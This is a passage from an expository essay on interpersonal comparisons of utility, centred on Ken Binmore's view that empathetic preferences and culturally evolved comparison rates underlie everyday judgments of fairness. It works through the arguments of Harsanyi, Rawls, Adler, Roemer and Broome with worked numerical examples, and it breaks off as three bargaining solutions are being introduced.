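# Empathetic preferences and the evolution of standards for comparing people's utility

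## Comparing one person's utility with another's, and Binmore's project

Interpersonal comparison of utility means weighing one person's gains and losses against another's. People do this whenever they decide who should have something that only one of them can have. Any theory of justice that adds up or balances different people's interests also requires such comparisons, and so it requires a comparison rate, the rate at which one person's units of utility exchange for another's. Since at least the 1930s, economists and philosophers have disagreed over whether such a rate exists and, if it does, where it comes from. Ken Binmore, an English mathematician who turned to economics and game theory, argues that people already use comparison rates when they judge what is fair, and that these rates come from cultural evolution.

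The economist John Harsanyi, on whose work Binmore builds, gave the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wants to give it to whichever friend would get the most out of it. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguished between comparing levels of utility (is Adam better off than Eve?) and comparing differences (would the concert add more to Adam's evening than to Eve's?). Deciding who should get the ticket requires comparing differences. So does utilitarianism, because the goal of utilitarianism is to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person requires comparing levels to identify that person.

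### What a unit of utility is

Modern economists use "utility" to describe choices, not pleasure. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern were writing the founding book of game theory but lacked a proper basis for its payoffs. Von Neumann's solution was to measure how much a person wants something by the size of the risk he will take to get it.

In *Jeremy Bentham*, Binmore (2011) explains how to build such a scale. We assign 100 to an outcome, WIN, that is better than anything under discussion, and 0 to an outcome, LOSE, that is worse. To find out what a fig is worth to Adam, we offer him a choice between the fig and a lottery ticket that pays either WIN or LOSE, and keep raising the chance of WIN. If he switches to the ticket when that chance reaches 75 percent, the fig is worth 75 units, which economists call utils, to him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern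 proved that anyone whose choices between risky prospects satisfy their consistency axioms acts as though he were maximizing the expected value of such a utility function.

The numbers 100 and 0 were arbitrary. If we had used 212 and 32 instead, the fig would be worth 167 utils and Adam's behavior would be exactly the same. In general, if a function *u* describes someone's choices, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are therefore conventions, as they are on a thermometer.

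Everything else on the scale is meaningful. For instance, Adam gains more from moving from *a* to *b* than from *c* to *d* exactly when he would rather have an even chance of *b* or *c* than an even chance of *a* or *d*, and we can observe which he chooses.

But none of this connects Adam's scale to Eve's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed nothing about how people interact, so comparing two people's raw utils is, as Binmore puts it, like asking which of two rooms is warmer without knowing whether both thermometers use the same degrees. Suppose Adam and Eve can spend the season either planting an orchard or digging a well:

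| Plan | Adam | Eve | Sum | Eve, with her unit halved | New sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchard | 60 | 20 | **80** | 40 | 100 |
| Well | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 | **110** |

On the original scales, the orchard has the larger sum. If we halve the size of Eve's unit, all her numbers double and the well comes out ahead. Eve hasn't changed, and she would still make the same choices. So no one can yet follow the instruction to "maximize the sum of utilities".

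To turn it into one, we multiply Adam's utils by a positive weight *U* and Eve's by a positive weight *V* before adding them. On the original scales the orchard gives Adam 30 utils more than the well does, and gives Eve 20 fewer. The orchard therefore has the larger weighted sum when 30*U* exceeds 20*V*, that is, when *U*/*V* is greater than 2/3. Only this ratio matters, and it is the comparison rate. (Moving the zero of Eve's scale would add the same amount to both rows and leave the ranking of sums alone, although it would upset a comparison of levels.)

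The difficulty is older than the modern theory. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, conceded of adding up different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears," a line Binmore (2009) uses as the epigraph to *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Lionel Robbins, an influential economist of the 1930s, concluded that such comparisons have no meaning, and Binmore complains that some students still learn this as dogma. Binmore thinks Robbins's conclusion doesn't follow, because although the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms supply no comparison rate, they allow further assumptions that do. He also thinks that if utils could not be compared, there would be little left to discuss in rational ethics.

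Harsanyi pointed out that if one situation of Adam's matches one of Eve's in level, and a second, better pair also match, then the step between Adam's two situations must equal the step between Eve's. This determines how many of Adam's utils equal one of Eve's, just as two matched readings are enough to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. It leaves open who does the matching and on what grounds. Harsanyi thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities. He was less confident about, say, admirers of very esoteric abstract art, who might be enjoying it enormously or might be deceiving themselves.

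Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected to using these utilities in ethics at all, arguing that they merely record people's attitudes toward gambling and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Binmore replies that it is hard to think of a more basic moral question than who should bear which risk. His reply seems fair for the arguments this theory will need, since in those arguments people choose while unsure who they will turn out to be. He also acknowledges that real people are less consistent than the axioms require, and that the theory does not predict laboratory choices very well, though it does about as well as comparable rivals.

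### Adam, Eve and the arrangements open to them

Binmore develops his theory through a fable in which Adam and Eve are the only inhabitants of the Garden of Eden. He uses "social contract" to mean any arrangement the two might live under, and only the pair of utilities it yields, *x* = (*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>E</sub>), matters. The feasible set, *X*, contains every pair they could reach by some agreement. One point in it is the state of nature, *s* = (*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>E</sub>), a name he takes from Thomas Hobbes. This is what Adam and Eve get if they fail to agree, and it is inefficient, meaning that both could do better.

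The fable leaves a good deal out. In his chapter for *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, Binmore admits that a society of two avoids the problem of coalitions, in which some people join forces against others. He also assumes that Adam and Eve know each other's preferences and options.

Which points of *X* could last? Binmore's answer relies on the central idea of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that each strategy is a best reply to the others. The Prisoners' Dilemma, in the version that Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, uses, gives each player a choice between a cooperative strategy, dove, and an aggressive one, hawk. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell:

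| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Adam plays hawk | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eve plays dove, Adam gets 3 from hawk and 2 from dove. If she plays hawk, he gets 1 from hawk and 0 from dove. Hawk is his best reply either way, and the same is true for Eve. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to play hawk and get 1 each, even though each would get 2 if both played dove.

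Binmore gives two reasons for caring about Nash equilibria. The first is that an authoritative book on how to play games couldn't recommend anything else, because otherwise some reader would do better by ignoring its advice. The second, which matters more for his purposes, is that an evolutionary process that keeps moving toward better replies can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, whether or not anyone involved is reasoning.

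Binmore regards the one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma as a poor model of human life, since a species that played it would never have become social. People deal with each other again and again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that both players follow the grim strategy, which is to play dove until the other plays hawk, then play hawk forever. Someone who sticks to dove expects 2 per round, or 2/(1 − *p*) in total. Someone who cheats now gets 3 once and then expects 1 per round, or 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Cheating brings no gain as long as *p* is at least one half. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, even without police or affection.

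Several game theorists independently found the general result in the early 1950s, which is why it is called the folk theorem. In this game, the lowest payoff to which Eve can hold Adam when he replies as well as he can is 1, since the worst she can do to him is play hawk. Eve's minimum is also 1. If the players are patient enough, expect to keep meeting, and can easily see what the other is doing, every pair of average payoffs in the feasible set that gives each of them more than this minimum is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game. Binmore thinks members of small hunter-gatherer bands could easily see what others were doing.

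This makes stable cooperation possible, but it also makes too many other customs stable. Suppose Eve always plays dove while Adam repeatedly plays dove twice and then hawk once. He averages 7/3 and she averages 4/3. Eve may resent this, but she would get only 1 if the custom broke down, so the custom is stable if both players are patient enough. The reverse custom, which favors Eve, is also stable, as is steady cooperation, which gives each player 2. There are infinitely many other stable customs.

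Le Pargneux (2025) notes in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of psychological research on morality as agreement, that Binmore expects efficient conventions to spread through competition between groups and through cultural transmission. But efficiency doesn't determine which of the three customs just described would prevail, since under each of them neither player can gain without the other losing.

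The outcome (2, 2) appears to treat the players alike only on these particular scales. If we halve Eve's unit again, the same custom gives 2 to Adam and 4 to Eve. Moving from steady cooperation to the custom that favors Adam raises his payoff by 1/3 of a util and lowers hers by 2/3, so the weighted sum goes up only if *U* is more than twice *V*. Game theorists call choosing one equilibrium out of many the equilibrium selection problem. Drivers mostly don't care whether everyone keeps to the left or the right, but Adam and Eve prefer different customs, so calling one of them fair presupposes some comparison between the two players.

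### The original position

Rawls and Harsanyi independently proposed a way of thinking about such choices. Harsanyi published a version of the idea in 1953, and Rawls called it the original position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People imagine that a veil of ignorance hides from them who they are, and ask what social contract they would agree to. Because they don't know whether they are rich, healthy or clever, they can't rig the terms in their own favor.

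From this common starting point they reached opposite conclusions. Harsanyi reasoned that someone who is equally likely to turn out to be anybody will want average utility to be as large as possible, which with a fixed population means the sum. The original position therefore leads to utilitarianism. Rawls wrote his book to provide an alternative to utilitarianism. He argued that people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then accept inequalities only where these bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. The requirement about inequalities is an instance of the maximin principle, which means making the smallest share as large as possible. (The two men part ways mainly because Rawls set aside the orthodox theory of choice under risk.)

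On the original scales, Harsanyi's sum favors the orchard, by 80 to 70, while maximin favors the well, where the smaller number is 30 rather than 20. Halving Eve's unit doubles her numbers and reverses both rankings. The sum then favors the well, by 110 to 100, and maximin favors the orchard, where the smaller number is 40 rather than 30. Rawls himself applied maximin to an index of "primary goods", such as income, opportunities and the bases of self-respect, rather than to utils. The problem remains, because someone still has to decide how much each good counts in the index.

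A person behind the veil needs a way to judge whether it would be better to be Adam with one plan or Eve with the other. Binmore calls a preference between such positions an empathetic preference. Rawls and Harsanyi both used principles from Immanuel Kant to defend the original position. Binmore objects in *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy* that those principles leave the comparison of utilities unresolved.

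### Binmore's thesis

Binmore's proposal joins the two problems. He argues that fairness evolved as a way for groups without a leader to select among the many efficient equilibria of the games people play with one another. It works like the original position, in that people settle what is fair by in effect working out what they would agree to if they did not know which of them they were going to be. He thinks this structure is part of human biology and common to the whole species, but that culture supplies the rates it uses to compare people's utility. People pick up these rates by imitating others without noticing, and the rates vary between societies and between contexts within a society.

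He compares this with language. He thinks languages share a deep structure, even though the French speak French and the Japanese speak Japanese. So he can hold that fairness is universal while granting that people in different places disagree a great deal about what is fair.

The claim is first about small matters. Binmore's (2007) examples in *The Origins of Fair Play* include who goes through a door first, how long Adam may talk before Eve's turn, who takes how much of a popular dish, and whose turn it is to wash up. People usually settle these so smoothly that they don't notice there was anything to settle. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by studying only the hard cases where the device breaks down. He hopes reformers might one day adapt the device to larger questions, but he presents his theory as a description of how fairness works and claims no moral authority for it.

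Binmore set out the theory in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, *Playing Fair* (1994) and *Just Playing* (1998). *Natural Justice* (2005) is a shorter and less technical account of the same material. He names David Hume as his philosophical hero. Hume explained in the eighteenth century how people with no particular kindness for each other come to exchange favors, because each foresees what will happen if he refuses. Binmore reads the folk theorem as a formal version of that insight. He also acknowledges a debt to the philosopher John Mackie, who denied in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that morality has any standing apart from human biological and social history. Mackie advised anyone who wanted to understand morality to read anthropologists and game theorists, and Binmore describes his own books as an attempt to follow this advice.

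Robert Sugden, an economist who shares Binmore's admiration for Hume, doubts that the two halves of the theory fit together. Commenting on Binmore's lecture, he used its example of drivers deciding who gives way. Sugden gives way to whoever reached the crossroads first, because he has learned that other drivers do the same. He doesn't reconstruct a bargain behind a veil of ignorance or compare his utils with anyone else's. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to extend to new situations, and people came to think it unfair to break the rule because they relied on it. On this view, Binmore has taken a theory about ideally rational agents and attributed it to evolution.

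Binmore replied that he too believes conventions develop gradually, and that Nash equilibria have an evolutionary interpretation as well as a rational one, so a theorist can sometimes switch between the two. But he maintained that fairness norms are special and that Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about how they work.

Sugden seems to be right about the crossroads. The folk theorem shows that people need some way of selecting an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that they use anything like the original position, and "first come, first served" requires no comparison rate. Binmore's account is more plausible for the popular dish, where the people at the table care that one of them is hungrier than the rest, or dislikes cheese. If people do have comparison rates, the rates should show up in divisions of that kind.

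## Empathetic preferences

Binmore traces comparison rates to empathetic preferences, which people express when they say things like "I wouldn't want to be in her shoes". Adam has a personal preference if he wants a fig leaf more than an apple. Someone who would rather be Adam in a fig leaf than Eve with an apple has an empathetic preference. We can call this person the judge, who might be Adam, Eve or a bystander.

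In *Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls*, Binmore (2008) uses separate utility functions for personal and empathetic preferences. A personal utility function *u* assigns a number *u*(*C*) to each outcome *C*. An empathetic utility function *v* assigns a number *v*(*C*, *j*) to each pair of an outcome *C* and a person *j*, where *j* is either Adam (A) or Eve (E). If *v*(*C*, A) is greater than *v*(*D*, E), someone with this utility function would rather be Adam when *C* happens than Eve when *D* happens.

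Being Adam includes having Adam's tastes, so a judge who can't stand figs has to consider what eating them is like for someone who loves them. Binmore uses this to answer the old joke about the golden rule, that we shouldn't treat others as we would like them to treat us because they may not like the same things.

### Empathy, sympathy and prediction

The theory depends on distinguishing empathy from sympathy, though people often use the words interchangeably. If Adam loves Eve, he is happier when she gets the apple. His personal utility function *u*<sub>A</sub> already reflects this, but it doesn't show whether he would rather be her. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who describes sympathy as concern for a person for that person's own sake. Empathy means taking up the person's point of view, and Darwall observes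 that someone can do this with complete indifference, or even out of cruelty. So Adam and Eve can have empathetic preferences about each other without mutual affection.

Adam needs more than knowledge of what Eve wants to form empathetic preferences. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes two accounts of how people work out each other's mental states. On one account, they reason from general laws of behavior, as a detached theorist would. On the other, they simulate the other person by pretending to have that person's beliefs and desires and seeing what follows. Either method might let Adam predict all of Eve's choices, including the odds at which she would swap a fig for a lottery ticket, and he would then know *u*<sub>E</sub>. But a card player who can predict his opponent perfectly may have no view about whether he would rather be that opponent,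 and *v* contains this extra information.

Binmore identifies empathetic preferences with the "extended sympathy" preferences that Patrick Suppes, Amartya Sen, Arrow and Harsanyi developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Harsanyi found the basic idea in a book that Arrow published in 1951. Adler points out that the name "extended sympathy" is misleading, since most of these writers had empathy in mind. Arrow used these preferences only to compare levels of utility, while Harsanyi also used them to compare differences in utility, which a comparison rate requires.

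### Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi begins by assuming that Adam and Eve both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>E</sub> describe how they choose between lotteries. He assumes the same of the judge, whose lotteries have positions as prizes. For example, a lottery might give the judge an even chance of being Adam with the fig leaf or Eve with the apple. We can derive the function *v* from the judge's choices between such lotteries.

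The remaining premise, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, links the judge's preferences to those of the people he is judging. Suppose the judge knows that he will be Adam but doesn't know which outcome will occur. According to Harsanyi, if the judge has empathized with Adam completely, he will rank lotteries over outcomes exactly as Adam does. The same goes for Eve. Harsanyi held this principle because he thought a person's interests depend on what that person wants, not on what others think is good for him.

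Now *v*(*C*, A) and *u*<sub>A</sub>(*C*) describe the same ranking of lotteries. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern functions that do this can differ only in their zero and unit, so there must be constants *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ*, with *α* and *β* positive, such that

*v*(*C*, A) = *αu*<sub>A</sub>(*C*) + *γ*

*v*(*C*, E) = *βu*<sub>E</sub>(*C*) + *δ*.

To fix the scales, Binmore assumes that Adam and Eve agree on a worst outcome, *L*, and a best one, *W*. He suggests thinking of *L* as everybody going to hell and *W* as everybody going to heaven. On both personal scales *L* gets 0 and *W* gets 1. The judge's scale also needs a zero and a unit, and Binmore sets *v*(*L*, A) = 0 and *v*(*W*, E) = 1. (This assumes that the judge would rather be Eve in heaven than Adam in hell, which seems safe.)

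That leaves two positions whose values no convention settles. Binmore uses *U* for the value of being Adam in heaven, *v*(*W*, A), and 1 − *V* for the value of being Eve in hell, *v*(*L*, E). Putting *L* into Adam's equation gives *γ* = 0, and putting *W* into it gives *α* = *U*. Doing the same with Eve's equation gives *δ* = 1 − *V* and *β* = *V*. The result is

*v*(*C*, A) = *Uu*<sub>A</sub>(*C*)

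*v*(*C*, E) = 1 − *V*{1 − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*C*)}.

Once we know Adam's and Eve's personal preferences, two positive numbers, *U* and *V*, fully describe the judge's empathetic preferences. The equations have four constants, but choosing the zero and unit of the judge's scale fixes two of them. One util of Adam's is worth *U* on that scale and one util of Eve's is worth *V*, so *U* and *V* are the weights from the previous section, and *U*/*V* is the judge's comparison rate. If the judge thinks he is equally likely to be either person, he maximizes his expected utility by maximizing *Uu*<sub>A</sub> + *Vu*<sub>E</sub>.

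### A judge with *U* = 0.8 and *V* = 0.6

In principle, we could find the two numbers the way we found the value of a fig. Suppose the judge is indifferent between being Adam in heaven for certain and holding a ticket that makes him Eve in heaven with probability 0.8 and Adam in hell otherwise. Then *U* is 0.8. Suppose he is also indifferent between being Eve in hell for certain and holding the same kind of ticket with a 0.4 probability of being Eve in heaven. Then 1 − *V* is 0.4, so *V* is 0.6.

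| Position | Calculation | Value to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam in hell | 0.8 × 0 | 0 |
| Eve in hell | 1 − 0.6 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Adam at 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Eve at 0.2 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Adam in heaven | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| Eve in heaven | 1 − 0.6 × 0 | 1 |

For this judge, three of Adam's utils are worth four of Eve's, because 3 × 0.8 and 4 × 0.6 both equal 2.4. Yet he would rather be Eve at 0.2 than Adam at 0.5, because he regards even Eve's hell as no worse than the midpoint of Adam's scale. Adam would have to reach 0.65 for the judge to be indifferent between being him and being Eve at 0.2.

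We couldn't have learned this from the comparison rate alone, which is the rate at which gains exchange for gains. Comparing levels also requires the judge's view of how the two scales line up. Comparing levels and comparing gains can favor different people. Suppose Adam is at 0.8, which the judge values at 0.64, while Eve is still at 0.2. The judge then considers Eve worse off, but he values another tenth of a util at 0.08 if it goes to Adam and 0.06 if it goes to Eve. Someone who maximizes the weighted sum would give it to Adam, while someone who wants to help whoever is worse off would give it to Eve.

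The values 0.8 and 0.6 depend on both personal scales running from 0 to 1. If we measured Eve from 0 to 100, *V* would shrink to 0.006, and the judge would make all the same choices. The judge's preferences are a better basis for comparison than raw utils because the weight changes to offset any change in Eve's scale.

### How far can a judge empathize?

We can watch Adam choose between a fig and a lottery, but no one can offer the judge a ticket that turns him into Eve. We can only ask him to imagine his choice, and imagined choices may not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Binmore answers that people reveal empathetic preferences when they judge what is fair, and he thinks these judgments are the only reason people have such preferences. On this view, the axioms idealize something people do roughly, and the case for them depends on how well the theory explains real judgments of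 fairness.

The argument also assumes that everyone knows the odds. Broome notes in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, from the same volume, that sensible people disagree about probabilities, such as the probability that Scotland will leave the United Kingdom. He uses this against a companion theorem of Harsanyi's, whose premises contradict one another when people disagree in this way. A judge imagining himself as Adam would face a related problem, because he would have to decide whether to adopt Adam's beliefs as well as his tastes.

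Acceptance is demanding too, because the judge must adopt both Adam's ranking of outcomes and his attitude to risk. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) points out that people may share someone's ranking but not his risk preferences. Suppose the judge is more cautious than Adam, so that *v*(*C*, A) is the square root of *u*<sub>A</sub>(*C*). The judge would then value moving Adam from 0 to 0.25 exactly as much as moving him from 0.25 to 1. A util of Adam's would be worth different amounts at different points on his scale, so no single number *U* could describe the judge.

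Accounts also differ on which of Adam's preferences the judge should accept when he imagines being Adam, such as whether he should share Adam's resentment of Eve's comfort. Edi Karni and John Weymark's version of Harsanyi's theorem includes everything Adam wants, even for other people. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* counts only what he wants for himself. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences. The derivation works with any of these rules if *u*<sub>A</sub> means the same thing throughout, but *U* will generally differ between them.

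Adler's objections are more fundamental. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare a possible life of Cleopatra's, ending in a Roman prison, with a possible life of Shakespeare's. To take on all of Cleopatra's attributes, Sue would have to be born in the first century BC. But the time of someone's birth is plausibly essential to who she is. If it is, there is no possible world where Sue is born then. Even if birth dates aren't essential, Adler thinks some attribute must be, and a judge can't take on an attribute that she necessarily lacks.

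Adler considers several solutions. Sue could ignore the attributes she can't have, but these might matter to how well Cleopatra's life goes. If a person's psychological history is essential to being that person, Sue would have to ignore nearly everything about Cleopatra. Sue could instead think "I am Cleopatra" the way an actor thinks "I am the prime minister". Adler replies that she would then be choosing between fictions, and might prefer a story in which she dies a homeless addict to one in which she is a contented accountant, simply because it is more dramatic. We could make her forget who she is, but she would then lack information that a well-informed preference requires. Adler also rejects comparing only what the two lives feel like from the inside. He thinks Shakespeare has a better life than an imaginary "Fakespeare" who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including his beliefs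 about his plays, but whose plays are junk.

Adler's second objection is that people can prefer one position to another for reasons unrelated to well-being. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit gets what he wanted but is no better off. Adler argues that empathetic preferences have the same defect. A judge who believes that wrongdoers should suffer may prefer being a criminal who goes to prison to being one who escapes, although prison is worse for the criminal. Similarly, a perfectly impartial judge wouldn't care whether he was the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society.

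The principle of acceptance rules out this last judge in most cases. If he never cares whether he is Adam or Eve, then *v*(*C*, A) = *v*(*C*, E) for every outcome *C*. Under acceptance, this requires *V* = 1 in hell, *U* = 1 in heaven, and identical utilities for Adam and Eve in every other outcome. The judge who wants to see criminals in prison is harder to exclude, because he is comparing two different people, and acceptance does little to restrict such comparisons.

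These objections are only partly a problem for Binmore. Adler wants to define well-being in terms of preferences, so he can't use a preference that fails to track well-being. Binmore wants to explain how people settle what is fair, which only requires that they have empathetic preferences and act on them. Most people can say whose position they would rather be in without consulting a theory of personal identity. But the formula with two numbers does require complete empathy, so it will fit better when the people involved grew up together than when one of them is a pharaoh. The prison example also suggests a risk of circularity. If the judge's views about fairness are already present in *U* and *V*, then *U* and *V* can't fully explain those views.

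Adler's own proposal replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. This avoids the problem of birth dates, since anyone can care about a person born in another century. But Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at once. When two people are involved, Adler therefore has her judge which of them is better off, but this assumes the ability we were trying to explain. Gandjour also notes that a sympathetic judge may consider Cleopatra's preferences without treating them as decisive, and without acceptance the formula no longer follows. He concludes that Adler's method can rank people by how well off they are but can't measure how much one person's gain is worth in terms of another's loss.

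### Does this kind of utility measure welfare?

A judge's rates may be well defined and still not compare welfare. Sen raised this problem in 1976, and Weymark and John Roemer developed it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a function that describes Adam's choices, but it doesn't show that this function measures how well off he is. If all his utilities are positive, the square of his expected utility would rank lotteries in the same order.

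Roemer gives an example in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian* (2008). Alicia cares only about her own welfare, and *x* dollars give her a welfare of √*x*. She is usually in rather low spirits, but gambling cheers her up, so her welfare from a lottery is the square root of the expected number of dollars. She therefore always chooses the lottery with the most expected money, and her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for *x* dollars is *x*. Bogdan is just like her. Suppose we can give $100 to Alicia and nothing to Bogdan, or $36 to each. A judge who accepts their preferences and weights them equally compares an average utility of 50 with an average of 36, and chooses the first option. Their average welfare is 5 under the first option and 6 under the second, so someone who wanted to maximize welfare would choose the second.

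Binmore begins his reply to Weymark's version of the criticism by clearing up an ambiguity in the term "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function", which can refer to a function on prizes or to its expected value, which is a function on lotteries. The function on lotteries describes how someone ranks lotteries no better than its square or square root would, so it has no meaningful unit. The function on prizes does have one. It makes sense to compare utils only when their unit is meaningful, so Harsanyi must have been comparing functions on prizes.

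Binmore concedes that this doesn't yet make a util the same amount of welfare everywhere on Adam's scale. That requires defining what it means to want one thing more intensely than another. Harsanyi followed von Neumann and Morgenstern in defining intensity by the risks a person will take, as in the comparison of even-chance lotteries described earlier. Binmore grants that other definitions would produce other measures of welfare, but he thinks Harsanyi's is the obvious one to try first.

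Though a critic of Harsanyi, Broome agrees with him on this point. If someone will accept one chance of a gain in exchange for two chances of a loss, it seems natural to say that she wants the gain twice as much as she wants to avoid the loss, much as one object on a balance can match two lighter ones. Using the square root of that ratio would be less natural. Broome doubts that we have an earlier, clearer idea of quantities of good that would justify rejecting this measure. Roemer's example depends on our having such an idea, since it stipulates how much welfare Alicia gets.

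Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, defend Harsanyi's choice of scale in a different way. They count people's utility functions as comparable if a common unit measures them all. An extra dollar would be such a unit if it always added the same amount to everyone's utility. The unit can be an abstract change in the state of society, as long as we can define it without mentioning anyone's preferences. They prove that when people's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms and are sufficiently varied, essentially the only comparable functions are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their suitably normalized logarithms.

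This is a substantial answer to the charge that Harsanyi's choice of scale was arbitrary. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels, so Roemer's example could still stand as an objection. They also don't settle the comparison rate, because several common units are usually available and can lead to different social choices. Picking one requires further economic or ethical reasons. The judge can't supply those reasons, because their method doesn't use empathetic preferences.

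The dispute over welfare seems not very serious for Binmore's purposes. One option Roemer offers is to keep Harsanyi's premises and the weighted sum but stop calling the result utilitarianism. Binmore wants to keep the name, but his theory does not depend on it. His reply to Arrow and Rawls also applies here, because the theory needs only a record of people's attitudes to risk, which *v* provides. The objection is stronger against anyone who wants the weighted sum to measure how well people's lives are going.

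### A private rate

Harsanyi's premises imply that each judge has a rate for comparing Adam's utils with Eve's, but they don't imply that any two judges have the same rate. Our judge equates three of Adam's utils with four of Eve's. Another judge, just as good at empathizing with them, might equate four of Adam's with three of Eve's. Binmore calls these comparisons intrapersonal because each one takes place inside a single judge's head. Adam and Eve can't use them to settle anything until they agree on which judge's rate to use.

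Harsanyi thought there was only one standard. He counted everything that might explain Adam's tastes, such as his genes, education and experience, as part of Adam's position. That leaves a set of psychological laws that determine a person's utility from their circumstances and characteristics. Because these laws are the same for everyone, he concluded that all judges would share a single "extended utility function" if they knew enough. On this view, when two judges disagree, at least one is mistaken. He admitted that we know very little about these laws and must rely on our own estimates, which will often be wrong, particularly for people from unfamiliar backgrounds.

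Broome thinks this is wrong. He values philosophy more highly than economics, and would rather have a philosopher's life and character than an economist's. He knows that he would value economics if he were an economist. But he prefers not to have an economist's values, and plenty of economists presumably feel the same way about his. Harsanyi proposed to include the cause of this disagreement in the description of each life. Broome replies that this only gives people one more thing to have different preferences about.

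Broome also notices that Harsanyi changes method when he compares the utility of his own new car with that of a friend's new sailboat. Harsanyi asks how much he would get out of the boat if he had his friend's skill and enthusiasm. Broome points out that this treats the benefit as already there for Harsanyi to estimate, so something other than preference must determine its size. If there is a fact about its size, well-informed judges might agree on it, but their agreement would no longer show that preferences alone can support the comparison, which is the core of Broome's doubt about basing utilitarianism on preferences.

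In *Harsanyi, Rawls, and the Search for a Common Currency of Advantage* (2008), Sugden identifies the same gap. Even if Harsanyi could perfectly simulate his friend's delight in the sailboat, someone would still have to decide whether that delight is worth more than Harsanyi's own delight in the car. Sugden sides with Rawls, who held that a person can make such a decision only from within his own conception of a good life. This fits the formula well, because complete empathy determines how *v* ranks Adam's prospects against one another and Eve's against one another, but leaves *U* and *V* undetermined.

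Harsanyi's other way to reach agreement was to change the judges' situation. Behind a sufficiently thick veil of ignorance, people forget both their identities and their empathetic preferences, so they have to form new preferences. According to what game theorists call the Harsanyi doctrine, rational people in identical situations will respond identically. Adam and Eve would then form the same empathetic preferences, and their shared rate could serve as a standard for comparing their utility.

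Binmore rejects this use of the doctrine. Even if it were true, he asks, how could ordinary people work out what rate perfectly rational beings would adopt after forgetting everything their culture had taught them, and why, if they could, should they use that rate instead of their own? He compares the procedure to inviting people to a pole-vaulting competition and not letting them bring a pole. The objection seems right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality axioms place no restriction on *U* and *V* except that they be positive, so even if identical reasoners would agree on a rate, as the doctrine holds, they have no basis for choosing 4/3 over 3/4 without further information.

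If Adam and Eve combine their private rates by averaging them, the result depends on whose utils they use as the unit. Suppose Adam's rate makes one of his utils worth 4/3 of Eve's, and Eve's rate makes it worth 3/4. The average is 25/24, which slightly favors Adam. If we instead ask how many of Adam's utils one of Eve's is worth, the answers are 3/4 and 4/3. Their average is again 25/24, but this time it favors Eve.

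A better averaging method would avoid this particular problem, but there is a more general one. Arrow's theorem concerns methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a single social ranking. Arrow required a method to work for every possible combination of rankings, to respect unanimous preferences, and to rank any two options solely by how individuals rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. Binmore cites a 1991 result by Aanund Hylland, who showed that a version of the theorem applies to private standards for comparing utility. The only methods that satisfy the usual criteria essentially adopt one judge's standard and ignore everyone else's.

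The geometric mean of the two rates, which is 1 in this example, treats Adam and Eve equally. It violates Arrow's last condition, because whether it ranks Adam's position above Eve's can depend on how strongly the judges feel about other positions. One could reasonably accept that violation. Binmore instead drops the requirement that a method work for every possible combination of standards. He expects social evolution to have already given people who share a culture similar empathetic preferences, in which case Adam and Eve would have few differences to reconcile.

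## Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, and the weights at which they agree

Suppose Adam and Eve share a rate for comparing their utilities. They could use it to maximize the weighted sum of their utilities, as a utilitarian would, or to make their weighted gains equal, as an egalitarian would. They could also ignore fairness and simply bargain. These methods usually lead to different outcomes, but there is a comparison rate at which all three give the same outcome, and Binmore's account of how such rates evolve depends on this fact.

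### Three ways to choose from the feasible set

Let *a* be Adam's gain over the state of nature, *x*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>, and let *e* be Eve's gain, *x*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>E</sub>. We assume that Adam and Eve can toss coins or take turns, so that any average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. Economists call a rule for choosing one point from the feasible set a bargaining solution, and Binmore uses these three:

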